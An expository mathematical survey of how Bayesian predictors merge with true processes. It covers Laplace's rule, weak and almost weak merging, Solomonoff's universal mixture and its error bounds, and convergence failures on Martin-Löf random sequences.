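By the law of large numbers, the share of ones converges to the true bias with probability 1, and so does the forecast. As Leike notes, Laplace's rule therefore merges weakly with every coin. It does not merge fully with any of them, because its continuous prior gives probability zero to the coin's exact long-run frequency. The distance over the whole future therefore remains 1.

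Suppose the true coin is fair and the number of ones is somewhat above half, as will often happen. The distances are then as follows, with those for 100 tosses approximate:

| Tosses | Ones | Forecast for the next toss | Distance, next toss | Distance, next 100 tosses | Distance, whole future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 100 | 55 | 0.549 | 0.049 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5,050 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 1 |

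After 100 tosses, the forecast for the next toss is good, but the forecast for the next hundred is poor because an error in the estimated bias shifts the predictions for all hundred in the same direction. The number of future tosses that the rule predicts well grows roughly in proportion to the number observed so far.

The Hellinger test leads to the same conclusion. For a fair coin, the expected squared error of the forecast after $n$ tosses is about $1/(4n)$. These errors go to zero, but their sum grows without limit, roughly as $\frac{1}{4}\ln n$.

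A predictor that uses Laplace's rule can still learn a good deal about the infinite future. After 5,050 ones in 10,000 tosses, the rule assigns a probability of about 0.84 to a long-run frequency between 0.49 and 0.51. It gives wrong probabilities for events that depend on the exact frequency, but no finite number of tosses can determine whether such an event occurs.

### How many processes one belief can follow

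No belief merges fully with coins of every bias, but Laplace's rule merges weakly with all of them. Noguchi characterizes which sets of processes a single belief can merge weakly with. He uses conditioning rules, each of which sorts all finite histories into finitely many classes. A process obeys a rule up to $\varepsilon$ if its probabilities for the next observation differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between any two histories in the same class. Coins obey the rule that puts all histories into one class. A process that shows L with probability 1/3 after an L and 2/3 after an R obeys the rule that sorts histories by their last symbol.

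Noguchi proves that one belief can merge weakly with every process in a set exactly when some countable list of rules covers the set. Each rule sorts histories into classes, and for each process and each $\varepsilon$, the list must contain a rule that the process obeys up to $\varepsilon$ from some time on. To prove that such a list is enough, he constructs a belief that forecasts each symbol by how often it has followed earlier histories in the same class, and that moves on to further rules on the list as data accumulate. The probabilities within each class can be any real numbers, so the set may be uncountable. Examples are the set of all coins, whatever their bias, and the set of all processes whose next observation depends on a fixed number of previous ones.

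No belief about sequences of zeros and ones merges weakly with every process. Given any such belief $Q$, Putnam's construction builds a sequence by always appending a bit to which $Q$ gives probability at most 1/2. The process that produces this sequence with certainty is always at a one-step distance of at least 1/2 from $Q$, so $Q$ does not merge weakly with it.

### The likelihood ratio, one step at a time

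One can also read weak merging off the likelihood ratio. Let

$$Y_t = \frac{Q(h_t)}{P(h_t)},$$

which is the reciprocal of the ratio $Z_t$ in the proof of the Blackwell-Dubins theorem. When an observation $x$ arrives, $Y_t$ is multiplied by $Q(x \mid h_t)/P(x \mid h_t)$. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if this factor goes to 1 with $P$-probability 1, then $Q$ merges weakly with $P$. The reason is that whenever the forecasts differ substantially, $Q$ gives some symbol a probability well below the true one. This symbol's true probability cannot then be small. If substantial differences keep recurring, such a symbol will turn up infinitely often, and each time it does, the factor is well below 1.

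The converse holds only in a weaker sense. If $Q$ merges weakly with $P$, the probability of a factor far from 1 goes to zero, but such factors may still occur infinitely often. For example, suppose that at each step $t$ from the third on, $P$ predicts a zero with probability $1/t$ and $Q$ predicts it with probability $2/t$. The distance between the forecasts is $1/t$, which goes to zero. But the sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so zeros keep occurring, and each one doubles $Y_t$.

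Under Laplace's rule, $Y_t$ goes to zero, which is why full merging fails, but it does so slowly. A coin cannot give the $\binom{t}{k}$ histories with $k$ ones a total probability above 1, so it gives each of them at most $1/\binom{t}{k}$. It follows that

$$Q(h_t) \ge \frac{P(h_t)}{t+1}$$

for every history and every bias. This is dominance with a constant that shrinks as the history grows.

### Almost weak merging

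Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), relaxed the requirement once more. Almost weak merging allows bad forecasts forever, as long as they become rare. With $P$-probability 1, the average distance must go to zero for every fixed $n$:

$$\frac{1}{t} \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} D_n(P, Q \mid h_k) \to 0.$$

Because distances lie between 0 and 1, this is the same as requiring the share of times with a distance above $\varepsilon$ to go to zero for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Checking $n = 1$ is again enough.

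Lehrer and Smorodinsky also found a condition that guarantees it, which Leike calls weak dominance:

$$\frac{1}{t} \ln Y_t \to 0 \quad \text{with } P\text{-probability } 1.$$

The ratio may go to zero, but more slowly than any exponential. (It cannot grow exponentially, since its expected value under $P$ is at most 1.) The argument is easiest to follow in expectation. The KL divergence over $t$ steps is the sum of the expected one-step divergences, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the average of the expected one-step distances by

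$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t(P, Q)}{2t}}.$$

This bound goes to zero if the total loss grows more slowly than $t$. For Laplace's rule, the total loss is at most $\ln(t+1)$, so the forecast's expected error averages at most 0.021 over the first 10,000 tosses.

The bound does not show when the errors occur. Leike illustrates this with an example by Daniil Ryabko and Hutter. In a simple version, the true sequence consists only of ones, and the predictor is certain of a one at every step except steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. It makes 19 of these errors in the first million steps. By step $t$ the predictor has halved its probability for the history at most $\log_2 t$ times, so $Y_t \ge 1/t$ and weak dominance holds. The predictor merges almost weakly with the truth, but not weakly, because the one-step distance keeps returning to 1/2. Spacing the errors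 further apart can make $Y_t$ shrink as slowly as one likes, but weak merging still fails.

How much such errors harm an agent depends on the stakes. Suppose that at each step a gambler may bet on a zero at odds of 2 to 1, which is attractive if she thinks a zero has probability 1/2. With a stake of one dollar, she loses 19 dollars in a million steps, or almost nothing per step. If the stake at step $t$ is $t$ dollars, her losses by step $2^m$ add up to $2^{m+1} - 2$ dollars, so the average loss per step never falls much below a dollar. If she stakes a quarter of her fortune each time, which maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth according to her own beliefs, she has 0.4% of it left after a million steps. If she stakes her whole fortune, she loses it all at step 2. Almost weak merging counts all steps equally, so it is a poor guarantee for an agent whose few bad forecasts might coincide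 with its most important decisions.

Almost weak merging is, however, the natural guarantee for some predictors, such as the speed prior. This variant of Solomonoff's mixture divides the weight of each program by the time it takes to write the history. If a program writes the first $n$ symbols of a sequence in $n^2$ steps, the speed prior gives these symbols a probability of at least a constant divided by $n^2$. This bound shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Leike concludes that the speed prior merges almost weakly with every process whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. Unlike Solomonoff's mixture, the speed prior is computable.

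### Good guesses with wrong probabilities

A predictor can guess well even if it does not achieve almost weak merging. If a coin's true chance of heads is 1/3, a predictor that believes the chance is 1/4 makes the same guesses as one that knows the true chance, so counting wrong guesses cannot distinguish them. The likelihood ratio reveals the difference. At a loss of 0.017 nats per toss, the belief in 1/4 typically gives a history of a thousand tosses a probability about 35 million times smaller than its true probability. This ratio declines exponentially with the number of tosses, and the forecasts never merge in any sense.

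Error counts can also differ when two predictors assign the same probabilities. Leike considers two people who both know that a coin is fair, one of whom always guesses 0 and the other always 1. Exactly one of them is wrong on each toss, so the difference between their error counts follows a random walk. After 10,000 tosses, the absolute difference averages about 80.

Accurate probabilities lead to good guesses on average. With two symbols, $Q$ and $P$ can favour different ones only if their forecasts lie on opposite sides of 1/2. Guessing with $Q$ instead of $P$ then raises the chance of an error at that step by at most twice the distance between the forecasts. Under almost weak merging, the share of steps with an extra error therefore goes to zero. Under weak merging, if the true probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2, both predictors make the same guesses from some time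 on.

A calibration test compares the forecaster's probabilities with observed frequencies. It collects all the steps at which the forecaster gave a one probability 1/4, and checks whether a quarter of them produced a one. For the coin with chance 1/3, a third of them will, so the forecaster fails. A forecaster who always says 1/2 passes this simple test on the alternating sequence 010101..., but fails if the test checks the odd and even steps separately. Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging*, show that notions of merging are equivalent to notions of calibration.

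### The ordering of the notions

Leike arranges the notions by how the ratio $Y_t$ behaves on true histories. In the table below, every condition after the first needs to hold only with $P$-probability 1. Extra errors are the errors a predictor using $Q$ makes beyond those of a predictor that knows $P$. The bound for dominance holds in expectation.

| Condition on $Y_t$ | Name | Kind of merging | Extra errors after $t$ steps |
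|---|---|---|---|
| At least some $c > 0$ on every history | Dominance | Full | At most of order $\sqrt{t}$ |
| Does not go to 0 | Absolute continuity | Full | At most of order $\sqrt{t \ln \ln t}$ |
| $Y_{t+1}/Y_t$ goes to 1 | None | Weak | A vanishing share of $t$ |
| $\frac{1}{t} \ln Y_t$ goes to 0 | Weak dominance | Almost weak | A vanishing share of $t$ |
| Always positive | Local absolute continuity | None guaranteed | Possibly a fixed share of $t$ |

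Each condition implies the next. Under absolute continuity, $Y_t$ converges to a positive limit, so the ratio $Y_t / Y_{t-1}$ goes to 1. If these ratios go to 1, their logarithms go to 0, and so does the average of the logarithms, $\frac{1}{t} \ln Y_t$.

None of the implications can be reversed. Absolute continuity holds for a fair-coin belief when the true coin is biased towards ones until its first zero, but dominance does not. Laplace's rule satisfies the third condition without absolute continuity. The predictor that errs at powers of two satisfies weak dominance but not the third condition, because its factor keeps returning to 1/2. When the true chance is 1/3, a belief that it is 1/4 gives every finite history a positive probability but satisfies none of the stronger conditions.

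Conversely, almost weak merging implies weak dominance under the same proviso as in the converse for full merging, but only if the factors $Y_{t+1}/Y_t$ also stay above some positive number. Without this bound, a few terrible forecasts can make $Y_t$ too small for weak dominance. Suppose a predictor gives a one probability $e^{-t^2}$ at each step $t$ that is a power of two, and probability 1 at every other step. If the true sequence consists only of ones, the bad forecasts are as rare as before and the predictor still merges almost weakly, but $Y_t$ shrinks much faster than exponentially.

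## What Solomonoff's universal mixture merges with

Solomonoff's mixture $M$ merges fully with every computable probability measure $P$. Leike's proof uses the fact that $M$ dominates $P$, meaning that there is a weight $w > 0$ with $M(h) \ge w\,P(h)$ for every history $h$. $P$ is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to $M$, as the Blackwell-Dubins theorem requires. The result covers every coin whose bias a program can calculate, every process whose rules change over time in a computable way, and every individual sequence that a program can output. If the ravens come from a computable process that never produces a non-black one, the probability under $M$ that all ravens are black goes to 1.

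The proof has a small gap because the Blackwell-Dubins theorem applies to measures, and $M$ is only a semimeasure. The probabilities $M$ assigns to the one-symbol extensions of a string can sum to less than the probability it assigns to the string.

### The missing probability

Solomonoff's step-by-step rescaling closes this gap:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(hx) = M_{\text{norm}}(h)\,\frac{M(hx)}{\sum_y M(hy)}.$$

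Suppose that after some history $M$ gives 0 a probability of 0.5 and 1 a probability of 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned. The normalized probabilities are then 0.625 and 0.375. Rescaling never lowers a probability, so $M_{\text{norm}}(h) \ge M(h) \ge w\,P(h)$. The normalized mixture is a measure that dominates $P$ with weight at least $w$, so the theorem applies to it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* assigns the missing probability to an extra symbol that marks the end of the sequence and can be followed only by more end symbols. In the example, the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The completed mixture is an ordinary measure over a larger alphabet. The paper defines the distance between two semimeasures as the distance between their completions, which extends full merging to semimeasures. A true measure $P$ never produces the end symbol, so the completed mixture dominates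 it with the same weight $w$ and merges fully with it. In particular, the predicted probability that the sequence will ever end goes to zero.

The true process may also be able to stop. If each semimeasure gives the empty history probability 1, completing a weighted sum of semimeasures gives the weighted sum of their completions, because missing probabilities add up like any others. The completed $M$ therefore dominates the completion of every lower semicomputable semimeasure, and merges fully with it. The normalized mixture $M_{\text{norm}}$ cannot do this, because it always assigns probability 1 to continuing. If the true process stops with probability 0.1 at each step, the predictions of $M_{\text{norm}}$ are off by at least 0.1 until the process stops.

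Leike describes another repair, due to Peter Gács, which removes the contribution of every program that eventually stops producing output and divides by the total weight that remains. The result still dominates every computable measure. All three versions merge fully with any computable $P$ on data drawn from $P$, so their predictions also converge to one another. The same is true of mixtures based on different universal machines.

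### Solomonoff's bound on the total error

As for any mixture, dominance limits the total of the expected one-step divergences:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\mathrm{KL}_1(P, M_{\text{norm}} \mid h_k)\bigr] = \mathrm{KL}_n(P, M_{\text{norm}}) \le \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

for every $n$. Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind in 1978. By Pinsker's inequality, each one-step divergence is at least twice the square of the one-step distance, so the expected squares of these distances add up to at most $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1/w)$ over the whole future.

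For a weight of $2^{-100}$, the total is at most $100 \ln 2$, or about 69 nats. Each error above 0.1 adds at least $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$ nats to the total, so the expected number of steps with such an error is at most about 3,470, however long the sequence runs. For errors above 0.01, the limit is about 347,000 steps. If describing $P$ takes a million more bits on a less suitable universal machine, the expected number of errors above 0.1 may rise to about 35 million, but it remains finite.

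The 69 nats also pay for the missing probability. Let $\delta_k$ be the share of its probability that $M$ loses after the history $h_k$, which was 0.2 in the example. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}_n(P, M_{\text{norm}}) + \mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \ln\frac{1}{1-\delta_k}\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\ln\frac{P(h_n)}{M(h_n)}\Bigr] \le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

Since $\ln\frac{1}{1-\delta_k}$ is at least $\delta_k$, the expected sum of the missing shares is also at most 69. So programs that stop producing output can have only a limited effect on predictions about a process that never stops.

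The bounds are even smaller if the predictor has to guess the next symbol. Suppose a program writes the true sequence and $M$ gives this sequence a weight of at least $2^{-100}$. Each wrong guess means that $M$ gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, which at least halves the probability of the history, so there can be at most 100 wrong guesses. For random sequences of zeros and ones, Leike proves that if the true probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least $\varepsilon$, the expected number of extra errors is at most $\ln(1/w)/\varepsilon$. With $w = 2^{-100}$ and a coin that shows 1 a third of the time, this is about 416 over the whole future. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* adds that the ratio between the predicted and the true probability also converges rapidly to 1.

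None of these bounds limits how late an error may occur. For example, a short program can output $10^{100}$ ones followed by endless zeros, so this sequence's weight in the mixture is not especially small. But until the first zero arrives, the sequence is identical to the simpler one of endless ones.

### Why a finite total implies full merging

A finite total is enough for full merging, even without the Blackwell-Dubins theorem. Let $R_t$ be the KL divergence over the whole future after the history $h_t$, which is the expected sum of all the one-step divergences still to come:

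$$R_t = \mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\,\sum_{k \ge t} \mathrm{KL}_1(P, M_{\text{norm}} \mid h_k) \Bigm| h_t \Bigr], \qquad D_\infty(P, M_{\text{norm}} \mid h_t) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} R_t}.$$

The expected value of $R_t$ is the tail of a convergent series after its first $t$ terms, so it goes to zero. At each step, $R_t$ falls on average by the one-step divergence at $h_t$, which is nonnegative. Doob's theorem also applies to nonnegative processes that never rise on average, so $R_t$ converges with $P$-probability 1. Its limit must be zero because its expected value goes to zero. Hence $D_\infty$ goes to zero as well.

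Full merging may be extremely slow, however. Let the true process be a single computable sequence. For every $n$, there is a program that copies this sequence up to step $n$ and then writes a wrong symbol. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to contain a description of $n$, whose shortest length is $K(n)$. As long as step $n$ lies in the future, this program keeps some weight, so for some constant $c > 0$

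$$D_\infty(P, M_{\text{norm}} \mid h_t) \ge c\,2^{-K(n)} \quad \text{for every } n > t.$$

Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. For example, the distance over the whole future cannot fall below a certain constant until step $10^{10^{100}}$, and this constant depends only on the few bits needed to describe that number. The distance therefore goes to zero more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero. Leike gives a bound of this form for the error on the next symbol alone. That bound cannot hold, because errors of this size would have an infinite sum. The errors on the next symbol are mostly tiny, but the distance over the whole future stays large because a deviation may come at any later time.

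### Coins with an uncomputable bias

There are only countably many programs, so for almost every bias between 0 and 1 no program can calculate it to arbitrary accuracy. $M$ still predicts such coins well, because it dominates Laplace's rule, which is computable. Laplace's rule gives every history of $t$ tosses at least $1/(t+1)$ of its true probability, whatever the bias. If $w$ is now the weight of Laplace's rule in $M$, then

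$$M(h_t) \ge \frac{w\,P(h_t)}{t+1}.$$

The total loss after $t$ tosses is at most $\ln(1/w) + \ln(t+1)$, which grows far more slowly than $t$, so $M$ merges almost weakly with every coin. For $w = 2^{-100}$, the loss over the first million tosses is at most about 83 nats, and the expected one-step error is at most 0.0065 on average. Leike derives almost weak merging differently, using coins with rational biases arbitrarily close to the true bias.

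$M$ even merges weakly with coins of almost every bias. Laplace's rule is a computable measure, so $M$ merges fully with it. Drawing a bias uniformly at random and then tossing the coin forever produces a sequence that follows Laplace's rule, so the distance between $M$ and the rule goes to zero with probability 1. This also holds with probability 1 for almost every fixed bias. Since Laplace's rule merges weakly with all coins, $M$ merges weakly with almost all of them. The exceptions, if any, form a set of length zero in the interval from 0 to 1, and for them the argument does not improve on almost weak merging.

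Full merging fails for every uncomputable bias $r$, at least for the version of $M$ with the end symbol. For some uncomputable biases, $M$ gives positive probability to the event that the long-run frequency of ones is exactly $r$, although Leike argues that this probability is zero. One example is Chaitin's halting probability, the chance that a universal machine halts on random input. No program can calculate it to arbitrary accuracy, but a program can produce better and better lower bounds. By adjusting the share of ones to the latest bound, a program can write a sequence whose frequency of ones converges to the halting probability, and $M$ gives this sequence positive probability.

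The argument works if the event also fixes the speed of convergence. For a coin with bias $r$, with probability 1, the frequency after $n$ tosses differs from $r$ by at most $n^{-1/3}$ from some time on. If $M$ gave this event positive probability, there would be a starting time and a finite input string such that, for most continuations of the string, the universal machine outputs a sequence that satisfies the bound from that time on. A program could then run the machine on all the continuations, take a majority vote on the frequency, and calculate $r$ to any accuracy. This contradicts the assumption that $r$ is uncomputable.

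The majority vote does not work for $M_{\text{norm}}$, because no machine with random input produces its distribution. But like any belief, $M_{\text{norm}}$ can give positive probability to only countably many long-run frequencies, so it merges fully with at most countably many coins.

Some uncomputable processes defeat the mixture altogether. Putnam's construction, applied to $M_{\text{norm}}$, gives a sequence on which the one-step distance never falls below 1/2. (No program can write this sequence, or $M_{\text{norm}}$ would merge with it.)

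The claim that the data come from a computable process is therefore a real assumption about the world. Sterkenburg notes that it could be defended by claiming that nature itself is computable, but he finds that claim hard to evaluate. As a fallback, he considers comparing the mixture only with computable predictors. On Putnam's sequence, $M_{\text{norm}}$ loses at least 0.69 nats per step. Its total loss on any sequence exceeds that of a given computable predictor by at most a constant, so every computable predictor must also lose at least 0.69 nats per step on average in the long run, which is about the loss from assigning each symbol a probability of 1/2.

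### Choosing one hypothesis

A mixture keeps all its candidates, which is expensive if there are many. The minimum description length principle selects a single one, namely the candidate $Q$ with the smallest value of

$$-\log_2 Q(h) + K(Q),$$

where $K(Q)$ is the length in bits of a code for $Q$ and the other term is the length of a code for the data based on $Q$. If $K(Q)$ is $\log_2(1/w_Q)$, this is the candidate with the largest current weight in the Bayesian mixture. Hutter, in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, proved in 2009 the result mentioned earlier, that this predictor merges fully with every process on a countable list. He assumes that the candidates are measures and that the sum of $2^{-K(Q)}$ is finite.

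His proof uses the fact that, with $P$-probability 1, either the ratio $Q(h_t)/P(h_t)$ goes to zero or $Q$ merges fully with $P$ on that sequence. If the ratio goes to zero, the total code length for $Q$ eventually exceeds that for $P$, and the principle no longer selects $Q$. On a finite list, the principle therefore eventually selects only candidates that merge fully with $P$. On an infinite list, it might keep switching to more and more complex candidates. Hutter rules this out by combining all candidates after the $m$-th into one measure. The probability that the principle selects such candidates infinitely often is at most $2^{K(P)}$ times the sum of $2^{-K(Q)}$ over them, which goes to zero as $m$ grows.

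The selection may never settle on the true process or any other. Hutter compares a coin of fixed bias with one whose bias oscillates around that value as it approaches it. Which of the two has the shorter code length can keep changing forever. This doesn't harm prediction, because by then both make nearly the same forecasts.

But selecting one candidate can lead to many more errors than averaging. Let the $i$-th candidate be the sequence of $i$ ones followed by zeros, with $K(Q_i) = 2\log_2 i$, and let the true sequence be the millionth. After $i$ ones, the simplest candidate that still fits is the $i$-th, which predicts a zero. Following the principle therefore gives 999,999 wrong predictions in a row. A mixture with weights proportional to $1/i^2$ makes at most 40 errors, by the halving argument.

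Hutter's theorem applies to the class of all computable measures, but not to Solomonoff's larger class, which also contains semimeasures. Even for the computable measures, no program can carry out the selection, because no program can list them all.

### Can a program approximate the mixture?

Critics often object that Solomonoff's mixture $M$ depends on the choice of universal machine. On some machines, for instance, a switch to ones after a long run of zeros is simpler than another zero. The usual answer is that the differences between machines vanish in the limit. Critics also object that no program can compute $M$, and the usual answer is that programs can approximate it, for example by limiting how long they run each candidate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that one cannot give both answers.

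Neth says that an approximation usable for betting should be a computable probability measure. By Putnam's construction, any such measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence and never merges with it. Two approximations may fail on different sequences. Suppose one gives half its weight to a certain computable sequence and half to a fair coin, while the other runs out of time before it finds the sequence and treats all data as fair coin tosses. If the data follow that sequence, then after ten symbols the first predicts the next symbol with probability 0.9995, while the second stays at 1/2 forever. Differences due to the choice of machine or approximation method may therefore persist in the limit.

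One could allow only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to each other. Neth replies that they would then all give probability zero to some of the same computable sequences, which is the kind of substantive assumption Solomonoff's mixture was supposed to avoid. A referee suggested instead that a person's real beliefs are given by $M$ and the approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem, but doubts that a physical agent can have beliefs that no program can compute.

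Sterkenburg agrees with Neth and adds that anyone approximating $M$ has to decide at each step when to stop calculating and make a prediction. If a program makes this decision, the resulting predictor is computable and Putnam's construction defeats it, but if no program can make it, the method can no longer be carried out in practice. Defenders can still treat $M$ as a gold standard that predictors approach with more computation. Sterkenburg objects that this gives little guidance, since any computable predictor counts as an approximation of $M$ for a suitable universal machine and time limit. He thinks it more useful to ask which restrictive assumptions a learning method makes and where they are appropriate.

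The dilemma is a strong objection to calling a computable predictor universal, but full merging is still possible on smaller classes. A program can list all sequences whose first $n$ symbols some program writes within $n^2$ steps, by running every program under this time limit and filling in zeros once the program exceeds it. A mixture over this list is computable for suitable weights and merges fully with every sequence on it. Two such mixtures with different weights come to agree on all these sequences, whichever universal machine their weights are based on. For each mixture, Putnam's construction still yields a computable sequence that it fails to predict, but no program can write that sequence within the $n^2$ limit.

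## Convergence on individual sequences

The merging theorems hold with $P$-probability 1, but an agent sees only one history. Since each infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, the theorems allow the forecasts to fail to converge to the true probabilities on any particular sequence. A sensible predictor could not converge to them on every sequence anyway. If a fair coin came up 1 forever, Solomonoff's mixture $M$ would move away from the true probability of 1/2 and predict ones with near certainty. We can only hope for convergence on sequences that look as if $P$ had produced them, an idea that the theory of algorithmic randomness makes precise.

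### Tests that a sequence must pass

In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined a random sequence as one that passes every statistical test a program can carry out. For each level $n$, a test lists finite histories, and $U_n$ is the set of infinite sequences that begin with one of them. The test must satisfy $P(U_n) \le 2^{-n}$ for every $n$. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every $U_n$, and it is Martin-Löf random for $P$ if it fails no test.

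The law of large numbers gives such a test for a fair coin. Let the $n$-th list contain all histories of at least $43{,}000 + 3{,}500n$ tosses with more than 51% ones. The probability that a fair coin ever produces one of them is below $2^{-n}$. A sequence whose share of ones exceeds 51% infinitely often is in every $U_n$, so it fails. Every sequence that a program can write also fails some test for the fair coin, because the $n$-th list can consist of just its first $n$ symbols.

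There are only countably many programs, so there are only countably many tests, and a sequence drawn from $P$ has probability zero of failing any given one. The sequence is therefore Martin-Löf random with probability 1. Schnorr randomness uses only those tests for which a program can also calculate the probability of each $U_n$, so every Martin-Löf random sequence is also Schnorr random.

Levin found an equivalent definition for computable $P$ that uses $M$ itself. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when $M(h_t)/P(h_t)$ stays below some constant $c$ along it. Dominance keeps the same ratio above a positive weight $w$, so on a random sequence

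$$w \le \frac{M(h_t)}{P(h_t)} \le c \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The total losses of $M$ and $P$ thus never differ by more than a fixed number of nats. Their forecasts may still fail to converge, because the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the sequence so far can rise and fall between two bounds forever.

### A random sequence that defeats the mixture

A standard textbook stated that $M$'s forecasts converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence. *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* (Hutter, 2003) asked whether this was true. A 2004 conference paper, *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, answered the question, as did its journal version, *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007). The journal version shows that the textbook proof is wrong and that the forecasts of some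 universal mixtures fail to converge on a Martin-Löf random sequence.

The sequence $\alpha$ is random for a fair coin. At step $n$ it continues with 0 if $M$ assigns the resulting history a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, and with 1 otherwise. The two possible continuations have a total probability of at most $2^{-n+1}$ under $M$, so the chosen one has at most $2^{-n}$, which is its probability under the fair coin. So $\alpha$ satisfies Levin's condition with $c = 1$.

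The sequence $\alpha$ is not computable, but if we read sequences of zeros and ones as binary expansions of numbers between 0 and 1, a program can approximate $\alpha$ from below. As the program improves its lower bounds on $M$, its approximations to $\alpha$ only rise, like those to Chaitin's halting probability. A machine can draw a random number between 0 and 1, wait until the approximation to $\alpha$ exceeds it, and then write out the number's expansion. If the number is above $\alpha$, the machine outputs nothing. The machine's output distribution $\nu$ is a semimeasure in Solomonoff's class.

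Suppose the history so far agrees with $\alpha$ and the next symbol of $\alpha$ is 0. All numbers that continue with a 1 are then above $\alpha$, so $\nu$ gives 0 probability 1. If the next symbol of $\alpha$ is 1, $\nu$ gives it less than 1/2. These errors largely offset the gains from the zeros, but whenever $\alpha$ has a 0 followed by a 1, the history up to the 0 still has at least half its fair-coin probability under $\nu$. Hutter and Muchnik therefore form

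$$M' = \tfrac{8}{9}\,\nu + \tfrac{1}{9}\,M,$$

which is also universal. At each such 0, $M'$ gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2. In a random sequence this happens at a quarter of all steps, so the average one-step error stays above about 1/24. On $\alpha$, even almost weak merging fails.

A variant of the proof shows that even an arbitrarily small weight on a peculiar hypothesis, instead of 8/9, can be enough. It uses a semimeasure whose ratio to the fair coin's probability keeps switching between 1 and 1/2 along $\alpha$. If the corresponding ratio for $M$ converges, the ratio for the blend of $M$ with this semimeasure cannot, so at least one of the two mixtures fails, though the proof does not determine which.

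This left open whether a well-chosen universal machine could avoid the problem, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still listed the question as unsolved. *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) settled it for mixtures by showing that every universal mixture fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence, namely the $\alpha$ built from that mixture.

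Part of their argument concerns the missing probability. One hypothesis in the mixture agrees with $M$ on all histories whose ones obey the rule for constructing $\alpha$, and gives all other histories probability zero. Along $\alpha$ it equals $M$, so its weight in the mixture never changes. At each 0 in $\alpha$, this hypothesis gives a 1 probability zero without giving the 0 anything extra, so it loses the probability that $M$ gives to a 1. That amount cannot shrink to zero, because the fair coin's weight in the mixture never drops below its initial value. $M$ therefore leaves at least a fixed share of its probability unassigned at every 0 in $\alpha$. The sum of the missing shares along $\alpha$ is infinite, whereas its expected value is finite for a sequence drawn from a computable measure.

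The forecasts for the symbols that occur do not converge to 1/2 either, which is much harder to prove. To derive a contradiction, Lattimore and Hutter assume that the forecasts do converge and remove half the weight of $\nu$ from the mixture. Since $\nu$ gives ones too low a probability, the remaining mixture gives them too high a probability, by at least a fixed amount at the end of each run of ones. One could use this regularity to describe long initial pieces of $\alpha$ in fewer bits than a random sequence allows.

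*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends Hutter and Muchnik's construction, and the argument about missing probability, from the fair coin to every computable measure whose next-symbol probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

These failures have limited consequences. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability zero, and $M$'s total loss on $\alpha$ stays within a constant of the fair coin's. Lattimore and Hutter also credit Miyabe with a proof that every universal mixture converges on all 2-random sequences, which pass even tests that use a device for deciding whether programs halt. The sequence $\alpha$ is not 2-random, since it can be computed with such a device. Martin-Löf randomness is not necessary for convergence, either. Hutter and Muchnik show that for some computable measures, $M$'s forecasts of the actual symbols converge on sequences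 that are not random. Nobody has found an exact description of the sequences on which $M$ converges.

### Mixtures that converge on every random sequence

Both counterexamples rely on semimeasures that lose probability, so an obvious remedy is to exclude such semimeasures. Hutter and Muchnik prove that the mixture $\xi$ of all computable measures, with weights proportional to $i^{-6}2^{-i}$, converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence of every computable measure. Their proof adds the measures to the mixture one at a time. Each partial mixture is computable, and the weights fall fast enough that later additions change the forecasts by only a finite total amount along any random sequence.

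The bound for individual sequences is much larger, and therefore weaker, than the one for averages. For the hundredth measure on the list, the expected sum of the squared Hellinger distances is at most about 97. The bound for a single random sequence is of the order of $10^{44}$, and it also grows with the number of bits by which $M$ outperforms the true measure on that sequence.

Hutter and Muchnik also construct a mixture $W$ that a program can approximate from below. For histories of length $n$, $W$ includes a hypothesis only once the total probability it has given those histories exceeds $1 - 1/n$. The troublesome $\nu$ has a total probability of $\alpha$, so if $\alpha$ is 0.9, $W$ drops $\nu$ from the tenth symbol on. Genuine measures pass at every length, so on long histories $W$ behaves almost like $\xi$ and converges on the same random sequences, though the speed of convergence is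 unknown.

Neither mixture dominates every semimeasure in Solomonoff's class. Hutter and Muchnik construct a sequence on which $\xi$'s loss after $n$ symbols exceeds $M$'s by at least $\sqrt{n}\ln 2 - \ln n$ nats, up to a constant. This bound is about 680 nats after a million symbols. However, the sequence is not random for any computable measure, and every computable process produces a sequence of this kind with probability 0. Both $\xi$ and $W$ dominate every computable measure, and the proof of full merging with probability 1 requires only this.

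Because no program can list exactly the computable measures, $\xi$ is hard to compute. Hutter and Muchnik conjectured that $\xi$ cannot be computed even in the limit, that is, by a program whose successive guesses converge to the right value with no indication of how accurate each guess is. They may be right for their particular list and weights, but another mixture of exactly the computable measures appears to be computable in the limit. The argument for this is short and recent, and has not been peer reviewed.

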